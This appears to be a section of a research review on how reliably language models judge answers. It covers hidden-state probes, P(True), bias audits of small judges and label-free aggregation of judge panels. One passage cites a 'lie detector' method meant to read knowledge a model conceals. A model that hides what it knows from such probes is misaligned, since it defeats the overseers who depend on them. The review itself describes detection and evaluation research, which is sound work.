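These results are much better than those of Gorbett and Jana, who found P(True) close to guessing on MMLU and TriviaQA, at 0.51 to 0.53. Their GSM8K results are inconsistent, with one set of figures averaging about 0.63 and another 0.46 for the same eight pairs. Differences in set-up may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Gorbett and Jana used the probability of "Yes" alone, whereas Yeom and colleagues compared the scores for "True" and "False". The prompt format can also have a large effect. When Yeom and colleagues switched Qwen3-8B to its reasoning-mode template but still read the score before any reasoning, AUROC on the new questions fell from 0.86 to 0.57. A near-chance result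 may therefore reflect how the researchers obtained the score more than the model's ability to judge answers.

### Finding a direction without correctness labels

Hidden states may contain information that is missing from the model's reply. Each state is a list of, say, 2,048 numbers, or a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. If correct answers tend to lie further along some direction in that space than wrong ones, a new answer's position along that direction can serve as its score. With labels, one can find such a direction by subtracting the average state for wrong answers from the average state for correct answers.

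Without labels, a researcher has to use some other structure in the data. Burns and colleagues (2023) used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method looks for a function p that converts a hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, and minimises

[p(statement) + p(negation) − 1]² + min[p(statement), p(negation)]²

The first term makes the two numbers add up to 1, and the second prevents the method from giving every statement 0.5. Nobody has to label the statements as true or false.

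*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for multiple-choice questions. The method records the model's hidden state for each option and subtracts the average over that question's options, which removes what the options have in common. It then finds the top principal component, the direction along which the remaining differences are largest. This direction was similar to one calculated from known answers.

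However, neither method guarantees that the direction represents correctness. The *Lie Detector* paper cites a warning by Farquhar and colleagues that unsupervised methods may instead find the most prominent feature of a text. Comparing options within a question rules out features of the question, but the options may still differ in length or style. The calculation also doesn't show which end of the line means "correct". The experiment used questions the model could answer because it was designed to read knowledge that a model conceals, but a judge also has to catch errors on questions it might get wrong itself.

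Using the model's uncertainty as a substitute for labels has not worked well either. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes (simple classifiers fitted to hidden states) trained on entropy-based proxy labels failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Separating a judgment from the wording of the reply

A direction can also stop working when the judging instruction changes. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, looked for a way to prevent this. They used many different instructions to have models judge whether an answer was correct. The models had to reply with "Yes" or "No" under some instructions, and with a letter or a sentence under others. Under one instruction, they had to judge whether the answer was *in*correct.

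They began with the difference between average states for correct and wrong answers under the ordinary Yes/No question. This direction, w, came from benchmark labels. To find what the instructions contributed, they recorded the hidden states for the same answer under two instructions and subtracted one from the other. They repeated this for many answers and pairs of instructions, then found the directions that accounted for most of the differences, typically about eight. They call these the expression subspace. Finding it required no correctness labels, because the answer being judged was the same in each pair. Finally, they removed the part of w that lay in this subspace:

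w_isolated = (I − EEᵀ)w

The columns of E are the directions in the subspace, and I is the identity matrix.

A two-number example shows why this can help. Suppose the first number represents readiness to say "Yes" and the second represents the judgment that the answer is correct. Under the ordinary question, a correct answer has the state (1, 1) and a wrong one (−1, −1). With w = (2, 1), their scores are 3 and −3. Under the negated question, the model should say "No" to a correct answer, so the states are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are then −1 and 1, which ranks the wrong answer higher. Removing the first direction leaves w = (0, 1), which gives the correct answer 1 and the wrong answer −1 under both questions.

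The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged its own answers to questions from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TriviaQA. The table shows average AUROC over 14 combinations of model and dataset. The "reply" row gives results from comparing the model's scores for its two permitted replies, much as P(True) does. The last row gives results from a new direction fitted to labels under each instruction. Of the instructions in the table, only the ordinary Yes/No one was used to find the subspace.

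| Score | Ordinary Yes/No | "Is it incorrect?" | "No" for a correct answer | "False" for a correct answer | "0" for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.788 | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.769 |
| Original direction | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| Isolated direction | 0.818 | 0.802 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| New direction with labels | 0.815 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.810 |

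The method largely separates the judgment from the form of the reply. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA under the negated question, the original direction scored 0.174 and the isolated one 0.829. The subspace also worked with wordings that Jang and colleagues had not used to find it, though slightly less well. Under the negated question, the median score fell from 0.81 to 0.79 in one test and from 0.80 to 0.76 in another.

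The practical gain is smaller for someone who can choose the instruction, because under the ordinary Yes/No question the isolated direction scored only 0.03 higher than the model's reply. The method as a whole is also not a label-free judge, since w requires labels even though the subspace does not.

Jang and colleagues also replaced the benchmark labels with the model's own Yes/No verdicts. The isolated direction then predicted those verdicts well even from states recorded under the negated question, with a median AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.354 before isolation. This shows that the verdicts remained readable when the question changed, but not that they were correct, since a direction trained on mistaken verdicts reproduces the mistakes.

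When a model judged another model's answers to TriviaQA and MMLU, a direction fitted to the judge's own answers scored within about 0.01 of one fitted to the other model's answers. This is encouraging for judges that have to assess different solvers, but the solvers in the study were of broadly similar size, and no judge had fewer than 7 billion parameters.

### What probes with labels can add

A probe trained with labels can beat some ways of reading a model's output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to calculate a direction in the model's hidden states. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 61.1% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly when they ranked the options with this direction, compared with 41.0% when they ranked them by text probability. For judging answers individually, the direction had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for text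 probability. But text probability is only one signal in the output, so these results don't show that hidden states contain more information than the whole output.

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters to reproduce DeepSeek-V3's ratings of solutions for qualities such as logic, fluency and factual accuracy. Most tasks used fewer than 100 examples per rating. The probes reached F1 scores of 80% to 90% when separating high ratings from low ones, and usually beat prompting the same small models by more than 20 points. But the labels were a larger model's ratings, not checks of correctness, and a fluent, well-organised solution can still be wrong. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, target correctness more directly with a small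 verifier that takes the solver's hidden states as input.

The fairest test of hidden states is whether they improve on signals already available. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output-based signals raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task whose labels depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were below 0.005. The identifier alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, so a probe could do well on this task without assessing the answer.

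Probes may partly be detecting how hard a question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, classifiers that used the model's own hidden states did no better than those that used another model's. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because different models tend to get the same questions right.

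Probes can also miss errors that resemble real knowledge. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling what it has learned, not whether its answer is true. One type of false answer produced states that formed distinct clusters and were easy to detect, but another produced states that largely overlapped with those of true answers, and standard detection methods failed on it.

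Labels from one task don't necessarily help with another, either. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction fitted to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, also helped on related MMLU subjects but failed on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In two of their models, the directions for these three benchmarks were nearly at right angles. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, likewise found that error-detecting probes transfer between tasks that require similar skills, but not universally.

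### From a ranking to a decision

To accept or reject answers by their scores, an operator has to choose a threshold. AUROC can't be used to choose it, since doubling every perplexity would leave AUROC unchanged but could turn many acceptances into rejections at the same threshold.

Perplexity has no natural threshold. When Qwen2.5-7B read Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA, mean perplexity was about 46,000 when only Llama was wrong and 97 when both models were right. A few extreme values can dominate such means, but perplexity can still be far higher than the 10 in the two-token example.

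P(True) values often aren't accurate probabilities, so 0.5 may be a poor threshold. With English instructions on Yeom and colleagues' new questions, Qwen3-8B gave a median P(True) of 1.000, although only 50% of its answers were right. P(True) still ranked right answers above wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but a useful threshold would have had to separate scores extremely close to 1. Under the reasoning template, the median was 0.516, so a threshold chosen for one template could not simply carry over to the other.

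Without labels, an operator can still flag a fixed share of answers for review, such as the 20% with the highest perplexity. This controls the workload but not the number of errors that get through. Suppose the ranking is perfect (an AUROC of 1) and the operator flags 20 of 100 answers. If 10 answers are wrong, the operator catches all of them and also checks 10 correct ones. If 40 are wrong, the operator catches 20 and accepts the other 20, so a quarter of the 80 accepted answers are wrong.

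A fixed share is more suitable for routing, where a system sends some questions to a stronger model. Gorbett and Jana measured how much of the accuracy gap between solver and judge routing recovered, averaged over every possible share. On MMLU, choosing questions by cross-model perplexity recovered 80% of the gap and choosing by the solver's own entropy recovered 55%, while choosing at random would recover 50% on average. To benefit, the operator needs a budget for the stronger model and reason to believe it is stronger on the task, but no estimate of the error rate.

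To set a threshold for monitoring, operators usually label a sample of answers, calculate the two error rates at several thresholds and choose an acceptable balance. To guarantee an error rate, they also need a sample large enough that the result is unlikely to be luck. They would have to check the threshold again after changing the solver, the prompt or the language, even if the ranking seems stable. For instance, Jang and colleagues measured their isolated direction by AUROC, which measures ranking, so their results don't establish that a single threshold would work across all the instructions they tested.

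## Audits of bias and inconsistency in model judges

An audit changes something that doesn't affect correctness, such as the order of two answers or the wording of the prompt, and counts how many of the judge's verdicts change. Many of these tests need no labels because they compare the judge's verdicts only with one another, which makes them useful for tasks without an answer key. But passing them doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, since a judge that accepts every answer would pass without ever changing its verdict.

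Most audits use pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Their results on answer order don't apply directly to a judge that rules on a single answer. Their results on length and tone might apply, but few researchers have tested this with yes-or-no verdicts.

### The order of two answers

Zheng and colleagues described position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Every judge they tested had it, and most favoured the first answer.

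Later small judges still had this problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, presenting each pair in both orders and allowing ties. Llama3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

Judges were inconsistent much more often when the answers were similar. In the main test, each of 650 questions had six answers, and the judge compared every pair in both orders. When six models of very different ability wrote the answers, Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 12.6% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 22.1%. When one model wrote all six, the rates rose to 38.8% and 57.3%. The rate for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, rose from 7.2% to 25.0%. In a smaller sample, people were inconsistent on 14.5% and 33.2% of pairs, but different people judged the two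 orders, so those figures include disagreement between people.

### How a judge can be consistent and biased

The largest of these audits, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026), collected about 541,000 pairwise judgments from 21 judges. The pairs came from MT-Bench and RewardBench, which mostly test preferences, and JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs are labelled for objective correctness. Qwen3-8B was the only small open judge. Seven newer models ran with built-in reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold when those models reason first.

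Qwen3-8B repeated its own verdicts more reliably than any other judge Norman and colleagues tested, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the largest position bias, at 0.192, compared with 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Position bias here is the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position, when each pair is shown in both orders.

A judge can have a perfect test-retest score and still favor whichever answer comes first. Suppose it compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. For 62 pairs it picks the same answer each time, so it picks the first one listed in one of the two comparisons. For the other 38 it picks the first one listed both times. It therefore picks the first answer in 62 + 76 = 138 of 200 comparisons, or 69%, which is a bias of 0.19 over the 0.5 expected if order had no effect. If the judge involves no randomness, repeating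 the same 200 comparisons produces the same 200 verdicts. Repetition can't reveal the bias because each comparison keeps its order.

The example leaves out ties. A judge that often calls a tie will choose the first answer less than half the time even if it ignores position, and this measure could count that as bias. Without ties, Llama 3.3 70B's score of 0.057 would mean that at least 11% of its verdicts flipped, but the audit reports a flip rate of 7.7%. The scores are therefore best read as rough indications.

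### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to summarize a human check of a sample of verdicts is the percentage on which the human and the judge agree, but this can make a poor judge look good. If a human accepts 80 of 100 answers, a judge accepts 90, and their verdicts match on 80, they agree 80% of the time even though the judge accepted 15 of the 20 answers the human rejected.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
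|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Human rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Krumdick and colleagues compared references using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a human accepts 80 of 100 answers as correct and a judge accepts 90, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The two agree on 80% of the answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so they would agree on 74%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. It is low because the judge accepts most of the wrong answers. A judge that accepted every answer would also agree with the human 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

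On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that percentage agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it. With three equally likely verdicts (first, second or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their percentages leave out the comparisons that people called ties. If kappa includes them, as the three-way labels suggest, much of the gap comes from calculating the two measures on different sets of comparisons.

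The JudgeBench results are easier to interpret and more relevant to correctness. Qwen3-8B agreed with the labels 64.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.29, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88. How well a judge predicted preferences on MT-Bench was a poor guide to how well it did on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

### Length, tone and other cues

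Norman and colleagues also found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in the two answers' length (below 0.011 for every judge). However, they compared answers as the solvers had written them. A more direct test is to add words to an answer without improving it, and the results are less reassuring. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama judge and two others preferred the lengthened answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that also process images and found them more vulnerable to added length than to a change of order.

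*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* provides one of the few sets of such tests on a small model. Qwen3-4B compared pairs of answers from RewardBench with its reasoning mode on and off. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same after each change.

| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Say that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
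| Name a supposed author, such as ChatGPT | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Attribute an answer to a member of a social group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about one author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Lengthen the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Reasoning helped most where one answer was verifiably better. On the benchmark's reasoning tasks, it raised consistency after a swap from 76.4% to 96.4%. On difficult chat questions, however, naming an author affected slightly more verdicts with reasoning on than off. The paper ran these tests only on the 4-billion-parameter model, though it also measured the accuracy of two smaller ones.

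These percentages also include changes due to chance, because the judge sampled its replies and a few verdicts would have changed even with an identical prompt. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) corrected for this by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the percentage of verdicts that changed on repetition. For example, if 3% of verdicts change on repetition and 15% change after a swap, the excess is 12 percentage points. They counted a judge as biased only if the excess was clearly above 5 points.

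An October 2026 audit covered seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Two of the typed models, Kev and Tev1, have 4 billion parameters. All eight typed models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the ordinary models from 2026 hardly did. None of those ordinary models is known to be small, so this doesn't show that small judges have overcome position bias.

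Emotional tone had the largest effect. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed model fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers in that test were meant to be correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. The result therefore shows that tone can outweigh clarity, but it doesn't show that the models would judge a correct answer wrong because of its tone.

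Most changes flipped verdicts that the typed models had been unsure of. An operator could therefore send uncertain verdicts to a person for review, although the tone test shows that even easy comparisons can be affected. Lukassen and colleagues also found that models with well-calibrated probabilities could still be biased.

### Instructions and examples for yes-or-no judges

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, studied verdicts on single answers. Eleven models, seven of them small, used reference answers to mark answers to 400 TriviaQA questions as "correct" or "incorrect". The task was easy for people, who agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

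Thakur and colleagues gave judges four instructions, ranging from 45 to 301 tokens. The best large judges stayed about as accurate or improved slightly with more guidance, while the other judges agreed less with people as the instructions grew longer. Small judges were also more likely to change their verdicts when the same list of acceptable answers was reordered, though Mistral 7B was an exception. SLMJury's personas affected some small judges much more than others.

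To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊. Then

true positive rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

true negative rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates were 0.77 and 0.82, which imply that it accepted about 96% of correct answers and rejected about 81% of wrong ones. For JudgeLM-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, they were 0.68 and 0.19, which imply that it accepted only 74% of correct answers and rejected 94% of wrong ones. Small judges therefore don't all err in the same direction, even on the same task. Some judges also accept replies with no relevant content.

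Worked examples in a judge's prompt can introduce leniency. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (November 2026), Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi tested Llama-3.1-8B as a yes-or-no judge of answers to questions about videos. The judge received only text, including the reference answer. Its prompt included four worked examples, each with a verdict, and the researchers varied how many of the verdicts were "yes".

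Three "yes" examples and one "no" example raised measured accuracy on the NExT-QA question set to 82.2%, which was 26.8 points above the average for the other example sets. On the other question set, MSVD-QA, the increase was 15.6 points. A surplus of "no" examples had no matching effect.

Ahmad and colleagues checked 200 NExT-QA answers against human verdicts, with a language model settling disagreements. The answers were the same under every set of examples, so the differences could only have come from the judge.

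| "Yes" and "no" examples | Judge accepts | Human verdicts accept | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 and 2, first set | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 and 2, second set | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |

With the first balanced set of examples, the judge's acceptance rate was within one percentage point of the human rate, but 82 of its 200 verdicts were wrong. Its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections almost cancelled out, and kappa was only 0.17. Balanced examples can prevent an inflated acceptance rate without making individual verdicts reliable.

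Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so the extra "yes" examples reinforced that tendency while the "no" examples had to overcome it. The table doesn't support this well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did. Ahmad and colleagues did not record how strongly the judge favoured each word, which would have tested the idea directly.

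The evidence for the asymmetry comes from one set of examples with a surplus of "yes" and one with a surplus of "no", and the "yes" set also had a different mix of question types. Single-example results point the same way, since prompts with one "yes" example gave scores 5 to 7 points higher than prompts with one "no" example. A more extreme surplus of "no" examples might still make the judge stricter.

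### Does a judge favour its own text, or better text?

Zheng and colleagues suspected in 2023 that model judges favour their own answers, but had too little data to tell. Even without favouritism, a strong model should often choose its own answer, because that answer is often the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests did not separate these justified choices from favouritism.

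Tasks with known answers help separate them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the main analysis used pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

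Models that were better at solving the problems chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer, that answer was the correct one about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer was correct in 95 of 100 pairs and it chose that answer every time. If it also chose its own answer in four of the other five pairs, it would have been right in 95 of the 99 pairs where it chose its own answer, or 96%. It would also have chosen its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer was wrong. Smaller models tended to choose their own wrong answers at a lower rate, but they gave more wrong answers.

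Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism, since a judge may prefer the answer it agrees with, whoever wrote it. A fairer test would compare its verdicts on its own mistakes with its verdicts on the same mistakes made by another model. Some evidence suggests that authorship matters too. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies.

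### Which remedies work

Reasoning before the verdict is among the best-supported ways to reduce bias and inconsistency. It made Qwen3-4B more consistent, and in the study by Chen and colleagues it made judges less likely to defend their own wrong answers. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), judges of images and text gained more from reasoning at 8 billion parameters than at about 30 billion. However, a very small model may skip the reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B often did so even with reasoning mode switched on.

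The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, but the result depends on how the two verdicts are combined. A common rule is to record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This avoids favoring either position, but it discards information, and many ties can produce contradictions. For example, a judge may rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C.

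*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up each answer's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, with the rest going to B. The totals are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so A wins. Under the tie rule, this would be a tie, because the judge prefers A in one order and B in the other.

With Llama-3.2-3B as the judge, the share of five-answer sets that contained a contradiction fell from 54.7% to 17.8%. Agreement with the human-checked labels rose from 72.1% to 78.9%. Part of that rise may come from fewer ties, because a tie counted as an error whenever one answer was better. The model has to read each pair twice, and the method needs the model's probabilities, which open models provide.

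Wang and colleagues also found a case in which reasoning did not help. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contradicted itself on 44.6% of four-answer sets, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary model. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Adding the probabilities lowered the reasoning-trained version's rate to 11.4%.

Swapping can also reduce accuracy. In *Judging the Judges*, it lowered three judges' accuracy on deliberately misleading answers by between 6.5 and 11.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results on these answers for three of the judges tested.

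Feng and colleagues tested whether several other remedies made verdicts more consistent. Having a judge write its criteria once for each question, then apply them to every pair, reduced inconsistency after a swap by 16.1%. Panels of different models were usually slightly more consistent than their best member. Debate among copies of Qwen3-4B raised inconsistency on the easier pairs from 12.9% to 33.4%, in line with SLMJury's finding that debate lowered that model's accuracy.

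Fine-tuning a model to judge had mixed results. On the harder pairs, M-Prometheus-7B was inconsistent 52.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the Qwen2.5-7B model it was fine-tuned from. JudgeLRM-3B was inconsistent 75.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Consistency correlated fairly closely with accuracy across the 13 general-purpose models that Feng and colleagues compared with labelled benchmarks, but a remedy could improve one without the other. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent on their tests.

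## Estimating and combining judges from their agreement alone

Comparing a judge's verdicts with one another can show that the judge is inconsistent, but not how often it is right. If several judges mark the same answers, however, their rates of agreement can be enough to calculate each judge's accuracy without anyone checking an answer. The calculation relies on two assumptions about the judges' errors, and small judges probably violate both.

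### Accuracy from pairwise agreement

In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) presented the triplet method, which analyzes judges in groups of three. They designed it for noisy sources of training labels, such as crowd workers and keyword rules, but the same mathematics applies to language models.

Write a judge's verdict v as +1 for "correct" and −1 for "wrong", and write the truth Y in the same way. The product v × Y is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong. Call its average the judge's skill:

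a = 2 × accuracy − 1

A judge that guesses has a skill of 0, and a perfect judge has a skill of 1. Calculating skill directly requires labels, because Y is unknown. But Y × Y is always 1, so for any two judges

v₁ × v₂ = (v₁ × Y) × (v₂ × Y)

The left side needs no labels. It is +1 when the judges agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average, m₁₂, is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Now assume that each judge is as likely to err on a correct answer as on a wrong one, and that one judge's error on an answer doesn't make the other's more likely. The average of the right side is then the product of the two skills, so m₁₂ = a₁a₂. Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first judge is

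a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

Suppose three judges have accuracies of 80%, 70% and 65%. Their skills are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the average products are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. Someone who saw only the verdicts would calculate the first judge's skill as √(0.24 × 0.18 / 0.12) = 0.6, which is an accuracy of 80%.

The square root does not determine the sign. Three judges with accuracies of 20%, 30% and 35% would produce the same three products as judges with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 65%, so the method has to assume that the judges are better than chance. *Embroid* (2023), which uses the same method to improve classification by language models, makes this assumption for every source. The assumption usually holds, but Zhou and colleagues found judges that did worse than guessing on hard questions with few answer options.

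The method also needs many answers when the judges are weak. With 1,000 answers, chance typically shifts each average product by about 0.03. If the smallest product in the example came out at 0.09 instead of 0.12, the first judge's estimated accuracy would be 85%. With more than three judges, Fu and colleagues reduce this noise by taking the mean or median of the estimates from all possible triplets.

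### Shared errors and shared leniency

More answers don't help if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the first two judges in the example share some errors, so they agree on 75% of answers instead of 62%. Their average product rises from 0.24 to 0.5, although each is as accurate as before.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when the first two share errors |
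|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| Third | 65% | 65% | 60% |

The method now overrates the two judges that share mistakes and underrates the one whose errors are independent. In the extreme case, three judges that always output yes agree on every answer, so all three products are 1 and the method rates each judge as perfect.

Leniency causes a similar problem even when the judges err independently. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each of three judges accepts 95% of the correct answers but rejects only 35% of the wrong ones, much like the judges in JudgeBoard. Each judge is then 65% accurate. The judges often agree because they all accept most answers, and the average product of two judges' votes is 0.45. The method therefore estimates each judge's skill as 0.67 and accuracy as 84%.

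*Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) gives a more general version that estimates the true positive and true negative rates separately, without requiring the two error rates to be equal. It does require the share of answers that are correct, which is the solver's accuracy and often what the operator wanted the judges to find out. In the example of the lenient judges, someone who knew that this share was 50% would recover the rates of 95% and 35%, while someone who assumed 80% would get 87.5% and 50%.

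Errors that judges share are harder to correct for. In SLMJury, the leading judges made mostly the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more errors from solvers similar to themselves, so judges that resemble the same solver may approve the same wrong answers.

### Nine judges worth two

Shared errors also make a panel's verdict less reliable than the number of votes suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

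Kohli calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors and converted the average, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, it was right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

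Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench's pairs of responses. Using judges from different developers didn't solve the problem, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. All nine models are larger than the judges considered here, so the exact numbers may not apply to small judges.

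A correlation of this size would make the triplet method greatly overestimate the judges' accuracy. If three yes-or-no judges were each 68% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, the average product of two judges' votes (coded as +1 and −1) would be 0.47, instead of 0.13 with independent errors, and the method would estimate their accuracy at 84%.

Kohli also tested alternatives to a simple majority vote. The 1979 Dawid-Skene algorithm, which needs no labels, alternates between estimating the right answers from the judges' votes and each judge's error rates from those answers. It scored 70.7% on the sentence pairs, slightly below majority vote, and 89.5% on a test of choosing between two explanations, where majority vote scored 88.7%. Weighting the judges by their true accuracy scored 72.2% on the sentence pairs. The best single judge matched the panel on the sentence pairs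 and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three tests, but identifying that judge required labels.

### Models that allow for shared errors

Dawid-Skene assumes that judges make errors independently, so methods that model the dependence between judges may still work where it fails. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) includes a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their votes depend on each other. In the most general version of the model, this term can differ between correct and wrong answers.

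They proved that ignoring such patterns can cause errors that remain however many judges are added. Suppose half the answers are correct. Each judge independently rejects a wrong answer with a probability of 70%, but verdicts on correct answers are correlated. For 80% of the correct answers, nine in ten judges accept, and for the other 20%, nine in ten reject. Every judge is better than chance. In a large panel, rejection by 70% of the judges means the answer is wrong, but rejection by 90% means it is correct. A rule that assumes independence treats 90% rejection as even stronger evidence of a wrong answer, so it misjudges a fifth of the correct answers, or 10% of all answers.

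This case is artificial, but the approach also worked on real data. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the weights and the pairwise terms without labels. The table shows accuracy in percent with six judges, all larger than the small models considered here.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independent errors | Pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80 | 82 | 90 |
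| Is a comment toxic? | 69 | 72 | 79 |
| Is a news summary accurate? | 60 | 61 | 68 |

These gains are much larger than any that Kohli found from reweighting votes, which suggests that patterns of agreement can contain useful information. But the main comparison leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether the panel did better than that judge alone. The summary task is the closest to judging correctness, and 68% is still low when about half the summaries are accurate.

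The fullest version also needs a fairly large panel. With six judges, it has 43 unknown quantities, and the frequencies of the 64 possible vote patterns give 63 independent numbers to estimate them from. With three judges, there are only 7 such numbers for 13 unknowns, so many different sets of values would fit the votes equally well.

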